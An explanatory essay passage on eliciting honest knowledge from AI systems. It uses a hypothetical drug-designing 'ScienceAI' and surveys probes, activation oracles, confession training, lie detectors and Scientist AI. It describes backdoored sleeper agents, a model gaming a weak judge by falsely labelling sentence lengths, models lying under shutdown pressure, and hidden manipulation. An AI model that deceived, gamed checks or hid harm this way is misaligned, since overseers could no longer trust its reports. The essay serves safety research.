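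In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe that needed hardly any examples. The company had trained models to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, when they saw a trigger. It compared the models' activations when the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" and when it was followed by "no", and used the difference as a probe. The probe detected when the models were about to misbehave. Anthropic left open whether this method would work on models that had become deceptive without anyone training them to.

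Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without known answers altogether. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Researchers take many yes-or-no questions and write out each one twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. Finally, they search for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two versions:

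loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. The second term penalises indecision. Without it, a probe could get a loss of zero by scoring everything 0.5. Suppose a probe scores "Does this drug damage the liver? Yes" at 0.9 and the "no" version at 0.2. Its loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

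A probe that always gives 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that gives 1 to whichever version toxicologists believe and 0 to the other. The loss rewards any signal in the network that flips cleanly between "yes" and "no", and truth is only one such signal. Swapping all the scores also leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers need some other way to decide which end of the scale means "true".

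Early tests with known answers were encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The best probe closed 89 percent of the gap between the model's performance with and without Bob, and 75 percent on questions harder than its training questions. The models evidently still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. The same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of cases closer to the SmartVault, in which every measurement looks good but someone may have tampered with them. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most sets but missed many cases of tampering.

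### Training on easy questions, or without answers

Easy-to-hard training uses questions whose answers people can check and relies on the model to behave the same way on questions whose answers they can't. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. Researchers can also have a weak model, instead of people, supervise a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to do this.

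As with the questions about cyanide and water, though, a human simulator would also get full marks on the easy questions.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no answers from people at all. Contrast-consistent search is one example. Another, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. The model gets a collection of statements without answers, and a search procedure marks each one true or false. It then scores the whole set:

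score = a × (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − number of contradictions,

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after seeing the other statements with their labels, and a is a constant that sets how much predictability counts. For instance, if two solutions to a maths problem reach different answers and both have the label "true", that counts as a contradiction. The procedure changes labels one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. Researchers can then train the model on the final labels. On small training sets, this has worked as well as training on correct labels.

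The method works because a capable model has already learned what true statements have in common, so it can detect the pattern in a correct set of labels. Labels that all matched expert opinion would also form a pattern, so the method could find those instead.

### Three conditions under which these methods fail

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual tests were too easy for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tested the methods under three conditions that developers are likely to meet in practice. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, for most experiments and the larger Llama 3.1 70B for some.

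Current methods may work less well when something in the data stands out to the model more than truth does. Canavan and colleagues took school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a note to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change in verb tense. The researchers think the character's opinion reduced accuracy more because it was more noticeable to the model.

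Another test used political claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was correct, every method except those that combined many probes produced labels that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

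This is the most worrying result for ScienceAI's drug, because expert opinion is likely to be prominent in what a model has learned about medicine.

Methods may also have to work when nearly all the training examples have the same answer. Developers who want to detect sabotage, for example, will have mostly harmless behaviour to train on. Canavan and colleagues tested how well each method separated safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

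The effect of imbalance was hard to predict. With maths problems, contrast-consistent search did badly when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect. In theory, subtracting the averages should have removed the truth signal in both cases.

The remaining condition is that some questions may have no answer the model could know. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about what governments ought to do. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. They measured what share of the variation in each method's scores came from the maths. A method that was confident only about the maths would get close to 100 percent, and one that was equally confident about both would get 50. No method that worked without the correct labels reached 60 percent, though some separated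 right from wrong maths solutions fairly well. If ScienceAI could not predict what its drug would do in thirty years, these methods might still extract a confident answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained probes on both easy questions and the contrast-consistent loss, hoping the easy questions would exclude irrelevant signals. They also combined up to 256 probes, in case one of them detected truth. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

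Larger models might do better, and the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model. But they also did not test models that were trying to interfere, and such models would make the problem harder. The researchers could see the failures only because they had the right answers. A developer who applied the same method to the drug would get a confident score even if the method failed, with no sign of the failure.

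### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe answers one question, and researchers have to build a new one for the next. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations along with a question in plain English, such as "What is this model hiding?". Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them in three steps:

- They ran the target model on a text and recorded its activations.
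- They gave a copy of the same model a question with some blank positions in it, and added the recorded activations at those positions.
- They trained this copy on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions asked about the target's instructions, some could be answered yes or no, and some asked for the words just before or after the recorded passage.

They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word from activations alone 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. Other models followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. These results are impressive because the oracles had never seen activations from models with secrets during training.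 But the oracles often guessed wrong and didn't indicate how sure they were.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions, among other changes. On their benchmark, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect oracle scores 1, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The oracles became less vague but still invented details. Asking repeatedly helped: in one test with secret words, single answers were right 47 percent of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94 percent were right. Only about a fifth of cases reached that level of agreement.

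Results also depend on whether people read an oracle's answers or its probabilities. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle said "no" almost every time, so it was right only half the time. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. Someone who asked it whether ScienceAI believed the drug was dangerous would probably get "no", and would have to compare the probability of "yes" with that for other drugs to learn anything.

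Bauer and colleagues also warn about text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the target was reading, then answers as any reader of that text would. An oracle that did this with ScienceAI would reconstruct the paper about the drug and give a reader's opinion of it, which would make it close to a human simulator. The researchers tried to write training questions that an oracle could not answer from the text alone, but whoever writes such a question still needs to know the answer.

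### Training models to confess

Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer and train it so that admitting a fault never lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers a user as usual, then receives a prompt to write a report that lists everything the answer should have achieved, states whether it did so, and mentions any doubts. A separate judge model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated and admits it can therefore be rewarded for both the cheating and the admission.

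Averaged over OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. It could mean that the model failed to confess one fault in ten, if it misbehaved in 44 percent of cases, or half of its faults, if it misbehaved in 8.8 percent. In most of the cases it failed to confess, the model seems not to have realised it had made a mistake.

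OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge got worse at assessing the letters as training went on, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

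Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the chances of reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the judge into accepting a fake solution. It does better by cheating. When it comes to confess, it might again have a 50 percent chance of getting away with a lie. But it can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check this, so an honest confession might succeed 90 percent of the time. In general, honesty pays if

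P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a denial).

For ScienceAI's drug, this comparison could go the other way. The judge might follow the explanation only 30 percent of the time if ScienceAI admitted that its paper hid a danger involving chemistry nobody understands, but accept the report 95 percent of the time if ScienceAI confessed only to careless references. Developers could give the judge more computing time and heavily penalize the model for leaving out anything serious, but the penalty works only when the judge detects the omission. They could also plant flaws and reward the model for reporting them, hoping that it will then also report flaws they don't know about.

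Confessions also mainly cover the model's conduct. The drug could be lethal because of an honest mistake even if ScienceAI truthfully reported that it had followed every instruction and taken no shortcuts.

Some related methods keep the honest part of the model separate. *Split Personality Training*, for example, puts its honest persona in a small set of extra weights that developers switch off during the model's ordinary work. The paper points out that training this persona therefore cannot change the model's normal behaviour, whereas confession training adjusts the weights that the model uses for everything. In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar add-on, called an introspection adapter, that gets a model to report behaviours it learned in later training. The adapter also worked on models trained very differently.

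### Can models tell when they are lying?

In November 2025 Anthropic compared methods of making models honest and detecting their lies across 32 dishonest models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. Simple methods did best. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 percent. Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. These results are encouraging, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest after training.

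Anthropic and others had trained many of these test models to say false things, but such a model may not be lying. A model that learns to call the sky green might still believe the sky is blue, or it might now believe the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) write in *Did you lie?* that this makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They examined seven families of test models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 new test models and used each model's written reasoning to confirm what it believed.

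Models also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of relevant questions, though nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. A confession from ScienceAI would therefore be stronger evidence if people first checked how often it confesses to faults it doesn't have.

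Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tried to train better lie detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026). They collected about 200,000 examples in which models had a reason to lie. Some models played a company spokesperson, and others faced shutdown if they did too well at chess. The researchers identified lies much as the MASK benchmark does, by comparing answers under pressure with neutral ones. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same models without training. The detectors seem to have learned what each type of lie looks like rather than what lies have in common.

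A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any special training, but its score may partly reflect knowledge of the facts. A model with that knowledge can recognise a false statement about a celebrity's criminal record without any information about the speaker's state of mind. It would have no such knowledge of ScienceAI's drug. Another difficulty is that about a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

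Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "Did you lie?" One explanation is that a model has no special access to the causes of its own answers. For example, if a model picks an answer because someone marked it with a star, then gives an unrelated reason, the part that writes the explanation may have no information about the star.

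*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how they would behave in various situations with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.22 when models had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce a given behaviour, and was 0.16 when they answered about AI assistants in general. Models also underestimated their own harmful behaviour by about 19 percentage points on average. A model might report facts about a drug much better than facts about its own conduct, but these results are a reason not to rely on ScienceAI's description of its own honesty.

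### Testing methods on questions that people can answer

The objection to track records also applies to all these experiments, because researchers can score a method only on questions that people can answer. A method that does well on maths problems might have found a signal for what is true or for what experts believe.

Researchers have several substitutes, but each solves only part of the problem. They can hide the answers from the method and use them only for the final scoring, as Canavan and colleagues did, and add the difficulties they expect in real use. This reveals failures that people have anticipated but may miss others.

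Researchers can also plant knowledge in a model, as with the secret words. Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves strong traces in the activations. Some of the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were also trained on ordinary conversations to weaken those traces, but real training is still much more varied.

A few models hide knowledge that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to avoid politically sensitive facts. The models often say false things about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. General honesty training helped elicit true answers, as did prompts that showed a few examples or left out the usual chat format. When asked to classify their own answers, the models detected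 falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. This test is more realistic than one with a planted secret, though people still know what happened at Tiananmen.

Honesty training can improve a model's answers even when the truth of the training data isn't the cause. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on conclusions, such as whether a text's author was male or female, and then tested to see whether it had become more honest about unrelated subjects, including Chinese censorship. The model's answers changed in the same way whether the conclusions were true or false. Any test of honesty training therefore needs a comparison model trained on false answers.

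Researchers could adapt the approach of Højmark and colleagues to test ScienceAI without knowing whether the drug is safe. They could make two copies of ScienceAI and train one to believe that toxicologists consider the drug safe, and the other to believe that they consider it dangerous. If the copies then gave different answers about the drug, ScienceAI's answers would depend on what it believes toxicologists think. An honest system's answers might also differ, because expert opinion is evidence, so the test would work best where ScienceAI had much stronger evidence of its own. Identical answers would rule out simple imitation of toxicologists, but they would not rule out imitation of some better-informed evaluator or show that the answer was true.

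### Explaining how the network works

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved from eliciting latent knowledge to more fundamental research. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in August 2026, estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's work as a backup for that case.

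The plan is to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave outside training, and then train it to avoid any bad behavior predicted. Suppose such an explanation showed that ScienceAI answered questions about poisons correctly because part of its network predicted what a toxicologist would say. Researchers could then predict that it would answer incorrectly about any drug that toxicologists misjudge, without having to know whether a given drug was dangerous.

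This depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation that people or machines could in principle find. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising regularities. The second is that finding the explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He gives this a less than 50% chance of being true.

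ARC is starting with far simpler networks than ScienceAI's. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs, but making the estimate ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many runs, and behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases may never appear. ARC wants to calculate such averages from the network's weights instead, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. In 2026 ARC published fairly general methods for some problems of this kind and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for small networks with random weights. Such networks have not been trained, so these results do not yet explain anything a model has learned.

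*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also questions whether an explanation of a large network would reveal a hidden tendency to scheme. Such an explanation has to leave most details out, and the tendency could be among them because it may contribute nothing to the performance being explained. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the organisation had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year before, though not necessarily more comforting answers.

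Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

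## Which questions about safety and side effects can the answers settle?

Even if one of these methods works and ScienceAI answers every question honestly, what people learn about the drug depends on what they ask.

"Will the people who take it die within a year?" has a clear answer. It covers every way the drug could kill within a year, including ways no toxicologist has thought of, because it concerns the outcome, whatever the mechanism. "Will people who take it die earlier, on average, than people who don't?" covers a longer period, but the answer could be favourable even if the drug kills some people, because it might prevent a larger number of cancers.

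The question "Will it change people in ways they would object to?" may have no clear answer. If the drug made people slightly calmer and slightly less curious, only some people would object, and the same person might object before taking it but not afterwards. ScienceAI could predict every measurable change correctly and still be unable to answer yes or no.

Other harms go unmentioned because nobody thinks to ask about them. Doctors who prescribed diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s might have asked whether it would hurt the mother or the newborn, but they would have been less likely to ask whether the daughter would get cancer as a young woman. Asking about outcomes can reveal harms whose mechanisms are unknown, but it misses victims and kinds of harm that nobody has named.

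### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues mainly want answers to questions that already make sense to people and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is happening. They call this goal narrow elicitation. A more ambitious version would also have the AI explain unfamiliar concepts, or warn people about influences on their decisions that they would disapprove of.

Many narrow questions ask why something looks normal. Suppose someone asks an AI system, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The system might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields and have no concept of a lasting chair. It should still answer "yes" if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If the chair looks the same because a thief secretly swapped it for a good match, it would be plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened. The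 system doesn't have to explain how the swap worked, which might involve physics that nobody understands.

The same reasoning applies to a patient whose liver tests look normal five years after taking ScienceAI's drug. People assume the results are normal because the liver is healthy. If they are normal because the drug interferes with the test, an honest system should reveal that this assumption is false, even if it can't explain the chemistry in terms a toxicologist would understand.

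Answers become less definite when people's concepts are poor. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, an AI system knows that viruses cause flu, but its questioners believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If they caught flu, the system should preferably answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist poisoned them, it should answer that there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague. But even the preferred answer leaves people believing in miasma. If toxicologists' idea of toxicity is similarly crude, ScienceAI could answer all their questions well without correcting it.

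People can sometimes avoid an unclear concept by asking where something came from. If an AI system makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. People can instead ask whether it grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. Likewise, if new tissue grows in a patient's liver, people can ask whether it grew from the patient's own cells through normal liver repair. A "no" would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove harm, since a drug that prevents cancer has to change some normal process.

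### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases then matter less, because people are obviously alive and healthy when things are going well. If that becomes debatable, something has already gone wrong. By this reasoning, a health authority could reject the drug unless ScienceAI gave a clear "yes" when asked whether recipients would stay healthy.

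They also sketch how an AI system could use narrow answers to choose between actions whose effects reach far into the future:

- The system predicts the possible futures that its actions could lead to.
- A person asks narrow questions about the people in those futures, such as whether they have eaten, and picks one to make the next choice. This would usually be a version of the same person a day later.
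- The system predicts whom that delegate would pick, then whom the next would pick, and so on many times.
- It takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

For example, Ana might compare a version of herself who took the drug yesterday with one who didn't. If the drug had made her violently ill, she would delegate to the version who hadn't taken it. If both seemed well, she would have little reason to prefer either, and later delegates, who knew more, would have to judge the difference. The system predicts all of this, so Ana doesn't have to wait years for an answer, but the method works only if the predictions are good enough.

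The procedure assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI systems carry out complicated plans. It also assumes that people will be content for the systems to provide only the basics until later generations have worked out what they want, and that both people and the systems can reason sensibly about the situation. Christiano and colleagues think a system could predict that distant generations will want to be alive and to have choices left, but they don't expect any system to predict those generations' opinions in detail.

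Small mistakes could add up over such a long chain. Suppose each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of leading to an irreversible mistake. Over thirty years, or about 11,000 choices, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about two in three. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk, because what they do today affects who will be choosing tomorrow. This reply is more convincing for gradual changes than for a drug that everyone takes at once, which would leave no untreated people to notice the change.

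### Chance, hidden plans and subtle manipulation

Narrow answers do not distinguish chance from a plan that works for reasons people can't understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10 and he picks 7. People have no better explanation than chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" even if tiny machines in Bob's brain had influenced the choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob replies "Paris", people assume that he learned it. If a machine had replaced that part of his brain, the answer "he knew it from school" would be false.

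Narrow answers expose interference only when the interference falsifies an explanation people already believe. People often change their minds for reasons they can't trace, so if ScienceAI's drug gradually made them more trusting, the answers might attribute the change to chance.

In Christiano and colleagues' main example of subtle manipulation, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to devote all their time to making paperclips. Nothing in those years would have looked wrong to the viewer. The delegation procedure would also fail, because the later delegates would sincerely approve of paperclips.

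The proposed remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone deliberately selects it. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements that looked equally good beforehand, and only one would have led to a life of making paperclips. The other 999 versions of the viewer would mostly dislike that outcome. An AI system could therefore judge the outcome by averaging their opinions, without anyone needing to detect or understand the manipulation. It could do the same for 1,000 drug recipes that looked equally good, of which only the recommended one made people more trusting.

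This remedy is unfinished because the system would have to predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, and nobody knows whether people could get reliable answers to such questions. The system might also detect that an adversary exists but be unable to infer which actions the adversary considered.

Averaging can also reject a good outcome because it is unusual. Suppose most mixtures of gases would slowly damage the judgement of people who breathed them for years. Ordinary air would then be unusual, and the average opinion would come from people with damaged judgement. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for conditions that closely resemble those in which humans have lived. That would keep ordinary air from being rejected, but it would count against any drug that changed the body in a new way, including a good one.

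It might also be easier for an AI system to make people pleased with a bad outcome than to produce a good one. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future judge a different possible future. People who had never taken ScienceAI's drug would judge what it did to those who had. The judges might have different preferences from the people who took the drug, which is one of the unresolved complications.

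### Honest mistakes and hidden probabilities

An honest answer can still be mistaken, and a more precise question won't help if no existing data reveal what the drug does after thirty years. A probability is more informative than a yes or no, but it may not show how the risk is distributed. Suppose ScienceAI estimates that a recipient has a 0.1 percent chance of dying from the drug. This could mean that the drug kills one recipient in a thousand, or that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing every recipient. If 8 billion people took it, the expected number of deaths would be 8 million in both cases, but only in the second case could the drug wipe out humanity. People would need to ask how likely each possible number of deaths is.

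### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that gives such probabilities and uses them to block dangerous actions. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop it. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", is true. Its training data would separate facts from claims. If a toxicologist wrote that a drug was safe, the data would record only that the toxicologist wrote this, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the drug was safe.

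Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a harm that its designers had specified. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the increase in log-odds:

increase = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, the increase would be about 3.7.

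The system could check other AI systems' actions in the same way. For ScienceAI's drug, it might compare the chance of a million early deaths if everyone took the drug with the chance if nobody did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the system might still block the drug at an estimate of 1 in 2,000 if the plausible range extended to 1 in 100.

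An ambiguous description of harm can also make the system more cautious, because Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to consider several interpretations. Someone would still have to choose the description, but one such as "changes that people would object to" could raise the estimated risk if the drug were harmful under one plausible reading.

### How far could people trust the estimate?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a limit on how much such a system can underestimate harm. The system considers many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that people choose, the true chance of harm is never more than

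the largest value of P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory), divided by δ × the true theory's starting probability.

This works because data rarely make the true theory look much less likely than it did at the start. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So a theory that predicts disaster still matters even if it looks unlikely.

Suppose that δ is 5 percent and the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 100. Suppose also that the largest value comes from a theory under which the drug is certain to kill, and that this theory now has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The bound is then 1 in 5,000. But if the true theory had started at 1 in a million, the bound would be 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. People can't look up the true theory's starting probability, because they don't know which theory is true.

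The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest including every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this won't help if ScienceAI's drug causes harm through a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

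The 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training could produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It proves that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors that any group with similar scores on the training objective contains at the start of training. C is how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

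They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can badly harm 100 users only if the predictor misjudges 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this figure only illustrates why such predictors might be rare.

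The argument offers much less protection for a drug that everyone takes, because a single underestimate of its risks could harm billions of people. The theorem is meant for harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and it doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Health authorities could ask the predictor again at each stage of a gradual rollout, but it might make the same mistake each time if it lacked the right theory.

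The paper discusses several other objections. Designers have to specify the harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do this, calling it an important and very difficult question. The network might contain knowledge that it can't put into words, so the system would only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Withholding an answer can also cause harm, because if the system blocked a drug that worked, people would go on dying of cancers the drug could have prevented.

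Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.01, and the increases added together, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would grow to about 69 percent. A total risk budget could prevent this, but the paper leaves its design to future work.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger systems that act on the predictor's estimates. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

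### Open questions and checklists

People could question ScienceAI from a fixed checklist or ask an open question such as "What would we object to about this drug?" A checklist makes it easy to compare drugs and notice missing answers. Short answers, such as a "yes", a "no" or a percentage, also leave less room for manipulation than a long essay, in which ScienceAI could mislead people by choosing which true statements to include. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI system that can only answer questions can still influence the world through its answers. One of its proposals is a "low-bandwidth" system that chooses from a limited set of answers that people have good reason to think are safe.

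A checklist covers only the harms that someone thought to include. An open question about side effects might have brought up cancer in the daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol. But answering an open question goes beyond narrow elicitation, because ScienceAI has to pick out the effects people would care about from thousands they wouldn't. If its answer doesn't mention an effect on memory, there may be no such effect, or ScienceAI may have missed it or left it out as something nobody would mind.

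Open and narrow questions work better together. People could ask ScienceAI an open question first, then turn each concern it raises into a narrow question and ask for a probability. If ScienceAI mentioned memory, they could ask how likely recipients were to lose more than a tenth of their score on a standard memory test within ten years. They could then add that question to the checklist for later drugs.

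They could also ask a narrow question that covers harms missing from the list: "If 100 doctors who had not taken the drug studied its recipients for thirty years, how many would conclude that it had harmed them?" The question has a definite answer, which the drug couldn't change by altering the doctors' judgement. But the question would miss any harm that the doctors would overlook.

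## Do truthful answers make the system safer to rely on?

Suppose that ScienceAI answers every question on a good checklist, and people then decide which drugs to use. The answers may make each adopted drug safer but also lead people to adopt so many more drugs that the total harm rises.

### Risk per drug and total harm

Suppose ScienceAI proposes 100 different drugs. Ninety are good and ten are harmful, and no expert can tell which are which. If people adopt ten at random, they can expect one to be harmful, a risk of 10 percent per adopted drug.

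Now they ask a reporter whether each drug is safe, and adopt every drug that gets a "yes". An honest reporter gives ScienceAI's best guess, which is sometimes wrong. Say it passes 2 of the 10 harmful drugs and, because of a few false alarms, only about 86 of the good ones. A human simulator gives the toxicologists' best guess, so it flags only harms they could have seen themselves. Say it flags 5 of the harmful drugs and passes everything else.

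| | Adopted | Good | Harmful | Risk per adopted drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drugs at random | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| All that the honest reporter passes | 88 | 86 | 2 | 2.3% |
| All that the human simulator passes | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |

With either reporter, each adopted drug is less likely to be harmful, but more harmful drugs are in use overall. To keep the number of harmful drugs in use below one, people would have to adopt fewer than 44 of the drugs that the honest reporter passes, or fewer than 19 of those that the simulator passes.

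People might reasonably accept more harm in exchange for 86 good drugs instead of 9. If each good drug counts as +1 and each harmful drug as −30, adopting ten at random gives 9 − 30 = −21, which is worse than adopting none. With the honest reporter, the total is 86 − 60 = 26. With the simulator, it is 90 − 150 = −60, much worse than adopting ten at random.

This kind of sum is unsuitable if a single harmful drug could kill most of humanity. The relevant figure is then the chance of adopting at least one harmful drug. For ten drugs chosen at random, that chance is 67 percent if they are chosen from all 100, 43 percent if they are chosen from those the simulator passes, and 22 percent if they are chosen from those the honest reporter passes. With either reporter, anyone who adopts every drug that passes is certain to adopt a harmful one.

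The simulator also lowers the risk from 10 to 5.3 percent only if toxicologists have not already screened the drugs. If they had read the recipes and rejected the five drugs they could see were harmful, the risk would already be 5.3 percent, and asking the simulator would not lower it further. The remaining drugs would seem to have passed a second check when they had not. An honest reporter helps only to the extent that ScienceAI knows more than the toxicologists. If ScienceAI knew less, its honest answers could let through more harm than the simulator's.

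### Replacing the drugs that fail

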